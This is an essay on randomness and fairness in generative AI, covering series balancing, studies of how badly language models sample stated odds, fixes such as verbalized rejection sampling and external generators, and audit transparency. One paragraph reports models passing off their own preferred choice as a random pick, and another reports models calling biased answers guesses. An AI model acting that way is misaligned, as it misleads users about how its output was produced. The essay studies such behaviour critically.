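*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal logic for checking a series of outputs against a target while a model is still producing it. Buda and colleagues illustrate it with an invented image generator that learned from 15 pictures of male engineers and five of female ones, and a target of equal shares. Suppose a user wants six pictures, and the first four show two men and two women. The last two can turn out in four ways, two of which give three men and three women,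 so Buda and colleagues put the chance of meeting the target at 1/2. But their calculation gives all four outcomes equal weight. If the generator produces men 75% of the time, the chance is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%.

When a series goes off target, the method removes the surplus. If a user asks for 12 pictures and the system generates nine men and three women, it has to remove six men, so the user gets only six pictures. To deliver 12 balanced pictures at these odds, the system would have to generate about 24 and discard half. Adding "woman" to half of the prompts and "man" to the rest would take less computation.

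In *Representative Language Generation*, Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) apply a similar requirement to the output probabilities instead of the finished outputs. At every step, the probability of producing something from a group must be close to that group's share of the examples the model has seen so far. This rules out a generator that eventually covers every kind of animal but makes 1,000 pictures of cats for each picture of another species. They prove that generators meeting this requirement exist under fairly broad mathematical conditions.

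Their requirement concerns fairness before the draw, so it doesn't guarantee a balanced batch. If a third of the examples are cats, a generator that meets it exactly and draws independently will still produce five cats in a row about once in 243 attempts. The target also comes from the data, so with Buda and colleagues' 20 engineers, the generator would have to produce men 75% of the time.

Group pictures can also show one user some variety. OpenAI's generator was much more balanced for groups than for single people. The entropy of 0.95 is close to the 0.99 for an overall split of 56 to 44, so almost all the variety was within prompts. The 100% figure for varied prompts is weaker evidence of balance, because groups contain more people. If 20 pictures show three people each, independent draws at odds of 95 to 5 would include both genders about 95% of the time.

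A developer could go further and require every group picture to include both men and women. If each person's gender were drawn independently with even odds, a quarter of the pictures with three people would show only one gender, and this rule would prevent that. Women could still make up half of all the people shown. But nobody who asked for three company founders would ever get three women, although real companies with three female founders exist. The pictures would also be more alike, because every group of three would include either one woman or two.

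Some series should show the same person throughout. If a user asks for a comic strip about a CEO, the same CEO has to appear in every panel. A user who asks for the last picture again with a blue tie doesn't want the man replaced by a woman to balance the series. A system that balances a series therefore has to count each person it has invented once, however many pictures that person appears in.

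### Replies as policies

A system can fairly easily keep count of its outputs within one conversation, but most users of a chatbot never see one another's conversations, and neither does the model that answers them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices" because many people with different needs may send the same message. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the message and looking for the best way to respond to all of them.

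Its main example is a question about which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. A few of the 1,000 users may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. When a task is dangerous enough, Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse its help.

This passage is about potentially harmful requests and doesn't mention who should appear in stories or pictures. In its examples, the best policy also gives everyone essentially the same reply. But a policy can also vary the replies. Given 1,000 requests for a story about a CEO, an AI could write 500 about women and 500 about men. Imagining all the users doesn't show what the right split is, but it does show that a fixed default means 1,000 stories about the same kind of person.

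The exercise would also have helped with Gemini, because it is about the people who might plausibly send one particular message. Of 1,000 people who ask for a picture of German soldiers in 1943, very few want a modern range of ethnicities, even if people who ask for football players do.

Anthropic also points out that Claude talks to a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to avoid making people's views more uniform. On a contested question, Claude can do this while giving everyone the same reply, by explaining several positions. But a short story about one CEO can depict only one, so any variety has to come from giving different users different stories.

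Suppose a developer wants half of a model's stories to be about women. The copies of the model that write them receive identical prompts and can't communicate, so they will all write about the same kind of person unless something differs between them. A counter shared by all users would solve this. So would a rule based on whether the user's account number is odd or even, but each user would then get the same gender every time. A random draw needs neither a shared record nor information about the user. This is a practical reason to randomize even if no user is entitled to a chance at either kind of story, provided the model's draws follow the odds the developer intended.

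## Whether a model's sampling is a real lottery

The simplest way to get half of a model's stories to be about women is to tell it to choose the character's gender at random, with equal odds. This is a fair lottery only if the model follows those odds and irrelevant details, such as which gender the prompt mentions first, can't shift them. Researchers test this by sending the same request hundreds of times in separate conversations and counting the answers.

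### Coins, numbers and names

Jang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's answers with survey results, also asked six models to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100 and to flip a fair coin, 200 times each.

| Model | Most common number | Share of the more common side of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 56% |
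| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 96% |

In 200 fair draws, about 87 of the 100 numbers would come up at least once. GPT-5.4 came closest, with 59. Gemini 3 Flash's coin could be fair, since 200 fair tosses are at least that lopsided about one time in seven. But the same model returned 42 in 91% of its calls, so passing one test of randomness seems to be weak evidence that a model will pass another.

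GPT-4o also failed to randomize when given unequal odds. When the researchers told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, again giving the more likely answer instead of sampling at the stated odds.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran statistical tests on 11 models across 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed all 15. These tests are strict, since a coin that landed heads 55% of the time would fail. In a task closer to the CEO request, the researchers asked six models to write image-generator prompts, each describing a person in a coat, and gave them the odds for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. The prompts systematically missed the demographic targets.

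Names matter more than numbers here, because a name can determine a character's gender and suggest an ethnicity. In an informal experiment reported in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for random first names about 37,500 times. "Marcus" made up 23.6% of the male names, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 100 times out of 100 with the plainest prompt. When asked for a female name from any culture in history and told to imagine all such names as a uniform distribution, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Amara" 105 times out of 105.

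Such habits can do harm when an agent has to act. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never inspected A or D. An attacker who noticed this could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% under equal odds. If a model recommended four equally good plumbers with the same bias, two of them would get almost no work.

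### What shifts the odds

The order of the options is one irrelevant factor that affects which one a model picks. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random item from the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", they favoured "left" and "right". In both cases the favourites were in the middle of the list.

The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a model's samples match the requested odds. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to toss 101 coins 100 times each, with the probability of heads ranging from 0% to 100%. They described each coin in four equivalent ways. Llama 3.1 70B's results were off by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of heads, and by 12 points when it gave both probabilities, heads first. The best wording varied by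 model, and longer reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help.

The language of the prompt can also affect how evenly a model chooses among options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks that asked them to choose at random among equivalent options. It scored the spread of 50 answers with the same normalized entropy as *GRADE*, where 1 is perfectly even. On the text tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English but 0.18 in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.1 in both.

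Saunders points out that a biased coin is still fair if the person calling doesn't know which side it favours. This doesn't make these draws fair, because anyone can learn a model's habits by asking it a few dozen times, and whoever writes the list of options can put a favourite in the best position.

Shuffling the options before each request would remove the advantage of position, but not a preference for a particular option, such as 42. To remove that as well, software could assign the options to the letters A to D at random and show the model only the letters. Each option would then have equal odds even if the model always answered C, but the shuffle would already be a complete lottery without the model's answer.

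### Stating the odds and drawing by them

These failures don't come from misunderstanding the instructions. When Xiao and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 sets of 100 coin tosses generated by ordinary software, the model was good at judging which coins could have produced them, but its own tosses mostly failed the same check.

Jang and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-4o with ten prompts on five tasks. When the model was prompted for one draw at a time, its draws averaged a total variation distance of 0.52 from the target distribution. Telling it about its bias or having it reason step by step lowered the distance to 0.43 at best. When the model output the probabilities and a separate program made the draws, the distance was 0.03.

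One of the failed prompts shows that GPT-4o has trouble picking random numbers. The prompt had it think of a random number between 0 and 1 and then look up the corresponding answer, as software does when it samples a token. With 70/30 odds, any number up to 0.7 means A. GPT-4o looked up the answers correctly, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

Asking for a list of 20 draws in a single response gave nearly perfect proportions, but this isn't a lottery either, because the items came in almost the same order each time and anyone who had seen one list could predict the next. Such lists are useful for describing a distribution, but a chatbot that answers a million separate users needs a million separate draws.

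A model may describe its answer as random when it isn't. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined four models' answers to social bias tests, specifically those in which the model said it was guessing, choosing arbitrarily or unable to tell. Random answers would score about 50% on the paper's measure, and a score above 55% indicates a preference for particular targets. Of the 20 combinations of model and test, 17 scored above 55%, and the highest score was 98%.

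Researchers have also asked whether models would recommend a lottery. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models a choice between two patients, with a coin toss as a third option, and found that they rarely took it, although people often did. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found the opposite in its medical cases, where models selected "decide randomly" in 79.3% of trials. That share fell to 59.1% when the option read "decline to choose". It isn't clear why the results differ, but a model that answers "flip a coin" has only recommended a lottery, and someone still has to carry it out.

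### Where the habits come from

Models learn from text that people wrote, and people are also bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number, people avoid numbers that seem too obvious, such as 1 or 50, and often settle on 7 or 37. Gu and colleagues suspect that models often pick 42 because it is common in the training data. But imitation alone can't explain why a model would give the same answer 200 times in a row, because different people have different favourites.

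Post-training accounts for much of the rest. It leads the model to put nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs, which researchers call mode collapse. When Gu and colleagues looked at Qwen3-8B's probabilities for a random digit, the base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version put 97% on two digits combined.

Jang and colleagues followed the change through the released versions of OLMo 2. The average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences, and 0.44 after training on tasks with checkable answers. More training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code was slightly better than its base model (0.17 compared with 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions was far worse (0.54). They also added different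 fractions of the weight changes from that instruction training to the base model, and the error grew with each increase.

The usual training methods don't reward a model for varying its answers, because they score one answer at a time. Answering 7 to "pick a number from 1 to 10" is fine unless every user gets 7, and a score for a single answer can't reflect that. Raising the temperature after training helps little, because recovering a 70/30 split from GPT-4o's probabilities would take a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

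### Making models better at drawing

#### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues adapted a standard statistical technique, rejection sampling, so that a model can carry it out in words. Suppose the aim is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The method works like this:

1. Ordinary software tosses a fair coin.
2. A prompt tells the model the target odds, the odds of the fair coin and the result of the toss.
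3. The model decides whether to accept the result.
4. If it accepts, the result stands. If it rejects, the software tosses again.

For the final odds to be right, the model should accept a result $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the target probability of that result, $Q(x)$ is its probability with the fair coin, and $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. Here $M$ is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should always accept tails and accept heads about 43% of the time. Out of 100 tosses, it would accept all 50 tails and about 21 of the 50 heads, and 21 out of 71 is 30%.

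The method reduced Llama 3.1's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6. A perfect sampler would still show an error of about 3 points, because each result is based on only 100 draws. The error fell for all four models, in most cases by more than half.

This works even though deciding whether to accept heads 43% of the time is itself a biased coin toss, because the model has to make that decision only when the coin lands heads. It should always accept tails. If it accepts heads 63% of the time, which is 20 percentage points too often, the final share of heads is about 39%, or 9 points too high.

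Part of the gain came from the prompt. When the researchers proposed heads every time, so that all the randomness had to come from the model, the error was 12 points, still lower than when they asked for a toss directly. The model usually left $M$ out of its calculation. When the researchers told it to include $M$, the error rose to 18 points.

For a fair coin, $M$ is 1, so the model should accept every toss, and the software's coin decides the result. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external sampler is better where one is available. They designed their method for systems that can't run code, and to find out what models can do in words alone.

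#### Random strings and training

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its answer from the string, so no outside source of randomness is needed. One way is to add up the characters' standard computer codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The codes for "kQ7z" add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so with options numbered 0, 1 and 2, the model would select option 2.

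The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because many slightly uneven characters add up to a nearly even remainder. In 24 of 25 tests on five models, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target by 51% to 99%. But when Gu and colleagues had models make up a seed for a random number formula, the models produced some seeds more often than others. A long string may leave more room for variation than a seed does.

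Developers can also train a model to draw properly, by scoring groups of answers. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small Qwen model answer each request 64 times and compared every answer's frequency with its target. The reward for an answer $x$ was

$$2\,(q(x) - \hat{p}(x))$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of the other 63 answers that were the same. If the target for heads is 30% and 42 of the other 63 answers are heads, another heads earns 2 × (0.3 − 0.667), or about −0.73. Answers that are too common lose reward and rare ones gain it, although no answer is wrong in itself.

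Training removed 79% of the avoidable error on most of the distributions the model had practised, but only 36% on types of distribution it had never seen. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the probability of heads fell from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times too high. The researchers also trained the model on two tasks closer to real use, drawing coloured balls from an urn and drawing answers from stated survey results. This removed at least 80% of the error on new prompts for those two tasks, and 61% to 72% on a task about book preferences that the model had never practised. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about two points. Arabi and colleagues trained only a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

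### Drawing outside the model

A random number generator avoids most of these problems. A developer who wants half of its CEO stories to be about women can have ordinary software pick "a woman" or "a man" at random and insert the result into the prompt. The developer can publish the odds, and neither the order of the options nor the language of the request affects them.

Care is still needed if the model runs the generator itself. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to make the draw, the results were almost the same every time, probably because each call started a new copy of the software with the same seed. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow that instruction. Requests that arrive at the same moment can also get the same seed. It is safer to keep one generator running for all users,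 or to give the model a fresh random number with each request. Larger models are good at converting such a number into a choice. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, for example, Qwen3-32B correctly selected the fifth.

But a generator can only draw from a list, and someone has to write the list and set the weights. That is easy for a coin, but for a CEO's gender, someone must decide whether the odds should follow the workforce, the population or neither, and the generator won't correct a bad decision. A developer could ask the model for the list and the weights, since models are better at stating odds than at following them, but the model's habits would then affect what is on the list. When Smith asked for names from all of human history, the models switched from Marcus and Emma to Ekundayo and Saoirse, which replaced a preference for familiar English names with one for names that sound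 diverse.

The draw also covers only the details on the list. If the software draws a gender, the model still supplies the name, age, clothes and plot. A thousand stories could be split evenly between male and female characters, with every man called Marcus and every woman called Amara. Adding age and ethnicity to the list would help, but no list can cover every detail of a story or picture.

For everything else, the model uses ordinary sampling, which is a real draw in that the seed can change the result. But nobody chose the odds, which result from the training data, the post-training and the wording of the request. The results are also predictable enough that someone who has asked for a few names can often guess the next one, so sampling is hardly a natural lottery either.

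## Whether random output hides unfairness

Suppose an image generator makes CEOs women 20% of the time, and a woman who asks it for a CEO gets a man. If she complains, the developer can truthfully reply that the next picture might have shown a woman. A generator with even odds would also have given her a man half the time, so one picture hardly distinguishes the two. A critic of random output can build a general argument on this:

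1. The odds of a draw reflect a decision about who should appear and how often.
2. Each output, taken alone, looks like chance.
3. Almost nobody sees the odds.
4. So the decision escapes challenge.

### Decisions that look like chance

When a developer specifies the odds of each output, those odds clearly reflect a decision. In ordinary sampling the odds are a by-product of training, but a developer who could estimate them by counting outputs and releases the model anyway has at least accepted them.

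A model's own preferences can also skew the odds. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in separate conversations, had them pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher, even when they had a clock tool that would have let them choose randomly. They mostly presented the pick as random, sometimes even when a summary of their reasoning indicated that they were deliberately choosing their favourite. A choice between hobbies matters little, but these users asked for a random pick and were given the model's preference as if it were random.

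Conversely, sampling can make chance look like judgement. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, asked a Mistral model which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which was an assistant. The prompt revealed only that one liked birdwatching and the other didn't like travelling. In one reply, birdwatching was a hobby people can enjoy locally, and Philippe was the manager. In another reply to the same prompt, birdwatching often required travel, and Elena was the manager. A user who saw only one reply would have no reason to suspect that another seed could reverse both the verdict and the argument for it.

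A single user can't tell how much an output depended on chance. It may look random when it isn't, or look like a reasoned choice when it is largely random.

### What it takes to see the odds

If a user knows that a generator uses a fixed default, they can see what everybody gets from one picture. A user who only suspects a default would need 59 identical results in a row to be 95% confident that anything else appears less than 5% of the time.

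Estimating a share takes longer. For a share $p$ and a margin of error $e$, the number of outputs needed at the usual 95% confidence level is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

The required number of outputs is largest when $p$ is one half. With a margin of error of five percentage points, it is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 385.

| Outputs from one prompt | Margin of error for a share near 50% |
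|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 2,401 | ±2 points |

An auditor would need 385 pictures for each prompt, because pictures of CEOs don't show how the model depicts nurses. An audit of 100 prompts would need 38,500 pictures. To measure the difference between two versions of a model to within five percentage points, an auditor would need 769 pictures per prompt from each version.

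No ordinary user will do this, but a developer or research group could without much work. Zheng and colleagues collected more than 50,000 texts for AP-Bench. Users could also pool what they receive, as the people who sent Snyder their ChatGPT pictures did. The odds are therefore hidden only from individuals, and how much this matters depends on what developers publish.

OpenAI published shares by gender and race for the image generator it released in 2025. Its April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and September 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* give no demographic figures.

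Other developers vary in what they report. Google's 2024 report on Imagen 3 included figures for perceived gender. Vladimirova and colleagues looked at several reports, mostly on text models. Of these, the Gemini 3 Pro model card concentrates on safety and review processes, and a DeepSeek report contains little or no explicit discussion of bias. The reports for Mixtral and GPT-5 mention results on BBQ, a standard test of social bias. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it, so readers couldn't learn from even a perfect score how often the model makes a CEO a woman.

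### Results that change with the test

Published figures help only if readers know how the developer obtained them. Vladimirova and colleagues showed this by testing one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four kinds of text. Their prompts described a man or a woman, Christian or Muslim, in one of four jobs. They searched the 3,200 resulting texts for stereotyped keywords. For whichever group fared worst, the keywords appeared in 23% of stories, 13% of workplace incident reports, 6.5% of job-applicant profiles and 4% of hiring memos.

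An auditor using a 5% threshold would flag the model based on the stories but clear it based on the memos. Changing only the seed could also change the verdict under a 10% limit. When the researchers ran one set of prompts with five seeds, the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

The two rates are consistent because they describe different tasks, and a story leaves more room for stereotypes than a memo does. Publishing either rate alone as the model's score is misleading.

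The temperature also changed the results for Philippe and Elena. When the prompt gave Elena the birdwatching, the model made her the manager in 50% of replies and Philippe in 26% at a low temperature. At a higher temperature, Elena's share was 26% and Philippe's was 28%. Vladimirova and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but each pair of figures comes from only 50 replies, too few for Philippe's two-point lead to show one. The fall in Elena's share is probably real.

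They propose that developers publish a Fairness Card with any claim about fairness. The card would list the prompts, the number of outputs for each, the seeds and temperature, the scoring method and how the developer handled refusals. They acknowledge that a developer could still select flattering prompts, but readers would see which ones it used.

#### Prompt multiplicity

Overall performance can also stay similar while individual outputs change greatly. In *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, Ganesh (2025) introduced the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where changing the prompt has this effect, and warned that it complicates audits.

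In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how much models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied after changes that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling the options. On the Med-HALT medical questions, GPT-NeoX got 29% right, give or take 0.4 points, whichever prompt they used. Yet its answer changed with the prompt on 52% of the questions. This figure includes every question on which any two prompts produced different answers, so it rises with the number of prompts tried. GPT-NeoX is also old and did badly on the test, so the figure is no guide to how current models behave. But the result shows that even when a model's average accuracy is stable, the answer one person gets can depend on irrelevant details of the prompt.

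#### Noise that hides bias

Random variation can hide bias from an auditor. A common test changes only the person's group in the prompt and counts how often the model's decision changes. But a model that samples its answers will sometimes change its decision even when the prompt stays the same.

For *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a Claude model ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Two runs on the same patient led to different decisions 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

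Suppose a model says yes with probability $p$ for one group and $q$ for another. As Bellibatlu and colleagues show, the chance that the two decisions differ is

$$\frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

Random output can hide bias from an auditor who only counts how often a model's decision changes with a patient's race. If the model recommends a painkiller to 60% of white patients and 50% of otherwise identical Black patients, its decisions differ in 50% of pairs. Noise alone would make them differ in 49%, which is the average rate at which the model disagrees with itself on the same patient. Bias adds only the square of the difference between the groups' rates, here one percentage point, so the auditor would almost certainly miss the ten-point bias. Counting the changes in each direction would expose it, because only the white patient gets the painkiller in 30% of pairs and only the Black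 patient in 20%.

Two models can also change their outputs at similar rates for different reasons. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) compares models that assess call-centre workers. Altering details that should have been irrelevant changed 10.57% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's assessments and 10.88% of DeepSeek-R1's. When the input stayed the same, Haiku's assessments never changed, while DeepSeek-R1's changed 9% of the time. Haiku's changes must therefore come from the altered details, but most of DeepSeek-R1's could be noise.

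### False ties

A draw with even odds can also be unfair if the options are not equally good. Suppose two patients ask a health assistant whether they can take a certain painkiller with their blood-pressure medicine. Choosing at random, the assistant tells one that it's fine and the other to check with a pharmacist first. Either reply might look acceptable in a quick review, but if the combination is risky, the pharmacist referral is better, and the assistant should have given it to both patients.

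Coarse scoring easily creates false ties. If reviewers score replies from one to five, many replies will get a four even though a more careful reviewer could rank them. Stone warns that lotteries exclude good reasons along with bad ones, and choosing among these replies at random would exclude any good reasons for preferring one that the scores missed.

People may dislike some lotteries because they doubt that the options are really tied. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a survey about what to do when several models are equally good. Participants strongly disliked choosing at random but were comfortable with using a more complex model. The paper suggests that machine learning may give people the impression that there must be some way to learn the best allocation. If so, the participants doubted that the models were equally good more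 than they objected to lotteries.

A developer who isn't sure whether options are tied could let the odds depend on estimated quality. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) recommends a rule in which a candidate's chance of selection rises in a straight line with its score, from zero to 100%. A small scoring error then changes the odds only slightly, as Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness requires. The rule suits a shortlist of grant applications better than medical advice, because it will sometimes select an option that the evidence ranks lower.

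#### Same facts, different decisions

A system can treat people inconsistently even when groups do equally well on average. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 Americans' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education levels and social status. Other runs of the models then decided whether each writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

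The share of writers who got money never differed by more than half a percentage point between the groups compared, so an audit of group averages would have missed how often the decision changed between versions of the same complaint. Two versions led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini. For 23% of the complaints, GPT-5-mini did not make the same decision for all 36 versions.

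Some rewrites accidentally changed a relevant fact, but excluding those that two other models flagged barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency. Priest also ran that model at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random sampling, so the inconsistency came largely from how the complaints were worded rather than from the random seed.

Priest rewrote every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by an estimated 94%, but it didn't reliably make decisions about individual complaints more consistent.

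### Whether arbitrary decisions wrong anyone

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. The paper calls a decision arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. For example, a lender might reject good borrowers because of a meaningless pattern in its data. The lender would be pursuing its profits inefficiently, but it doesn't owe borrowers efficiency.

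The principle that like cases should be treated alike doesn't change their view. People are alike only with respect to some purpose. If the purpose is to find profitable borrowers, treating two equally profitable borrowers differently is just another way of doing that badly.

Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions, such as when someone has relied on criteria that an employer announced, or in criminal courts, which owe defendants accuracy. A benefits office seems similar to the courts, because its rules entitle people to money and refusing a qualified applicant denies them what they are owed. Patients likewise rely on medical advice being right. In these cases, different answers to the same question are evidence of a mistake, because at most one of two contradictory answers can be correct, whereas two different stories about a CEO don't contradict each other.

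#### One error everywhere, or many errors spread by lot

Creel and Hellman worry about the same mistake being repeated everywhere, as when many employers use the same ranking. They suggest keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. If one model overlooks Alice and another overlooks Juan, both will sometimes be shortlisted. Creel and Hellman argue that errors that can't be removed should be spread out so that they don't always fall on the same people.

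Suppose 100 people each ask a benefits assistant 12 questions a year, and it gets 10% of them wrong. If the errors depend on how people write, the same ten people might get all 120 wrong answers. If the errors fall at random, each person gets 1.2 wrong answers on average, and about 72 people get at least one. Spreading the errors is fairer if each does a little damage that adds up, because nobody gets wrong answers all year. It is worse if a single wrong answer can make someone lose their home, since it exposes about 72 people to that risk instead of ten.

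Random errors are also easier to notice. If each yes-or-no answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, someone who asks twice will get contradictory answers 18% of the time. Asking again doesn't reveal an error that never varies. According to Ganesh and colleagues, persistent errors spread misinformation, while random ones erode trust and let people select whichever answer suits them.

A fixed rule can hide arbitrariness better than a draw does. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models of the same type on different samples from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about a person. For nearly a quarter of the people it was about one half, so the prediction was effectively a coin toss. For about half of the people it was below 0.7,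 meaning at most 82 of the 101 models made the same prediction.

A court would normally use one such model, which would look consistent because it would give a defendant the same prediction every time. Cooper, Lee and colleagues recommend combining many models and making no prediction when they disagree too much. Someone then has to decide those cases by other means, which is the right response to a false tie. The researchers also found that arbitrariness can affect groups unequally. In a dataset about income, it was more common among men than women.

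*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) argues that lawyers overlook such problems because they concentrate on individual outcomes and error rates. It says legal analysis should consider the whole distribution of results a system could have produced. The woman with one picture of a male CEO would also need that distribution to make her case.

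### What makes a draw open

A developer that publishes odds of 50% women and 50% men for CEOs is more open about its values than one that calls its model's all-male output the neutral or most likely result. Both have taken a position, but the first has stated it, so anyone can dispute it.

But the odds have to be public, and a real lottery doesn't ensure that. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a child's chance of a place at a given New York City school depends on priority rules as well as a random number, and officials don't disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrets and a fear that parents would game the system. A family whose child misses out can't tell how much of the result was due to bad luck and how much to the rules.

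Some organizers of citizens' assemblies make the odds of selection public. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a "transparent lottery" in which software produces a list of, say, 1,000 possible panels, and the organizers then draw one in public, for instance with a lottery machine. A volunteer who appears on 60 of the panels can count them and know that their chance is 6%. The software still influences who is likely to serve, but everyone can see the result of that influence before the draw.

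A model's draws can be open in the same way if the developer meets four conditions, each of which blocks part of the critic's argument:

- **A defended acceptable set.** The developer says which options are in the draw and why none is clearly better than the others. For the gender of an invented CEO this is easy. For a question about combining two medicines, the set may contain only one answer, and then there is nothing to draw.
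- **Stated odds.** The developer publishes the odds for each kind of request and the reason for them, such as workforce shares or equal shares. It should also publish what the finished system produces, along with the prompts and settings of the test, since a model may not follow the odds in its instructions.
- **A record of draws.** One user can't check a claim of even odds, but an outsider with thousands of logged draws can. The log should contain the results and not just the seeds, because a rerun may not reproduce them. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model running on a company's servers still disagreed with itself in 22 of 960 comparisons at temperature 0.
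- **A way to override.** The system tells the user which details it drew and lets them specify something else. The word "random" should appear only where software actually made a draw.

The log has to record users' overrides separately from random draws. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a picture of a CEO, 200 of them specify a man, and the system chooses a man or a woman at even odds for the other 800. Women will appear in about 40% of the pictures. Without that record, an auditor would conclude that the draw was biased.

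These conditions matter to different people. An override helps the user who wanted another picture, but it doesn't help women who object to how the generator depicts CEOs in general and may never use it. Those women need the stated odds and the record. Even then, they can challenge only the details that the developer chose to list, so the list should include any detail that people have good reason to contest.
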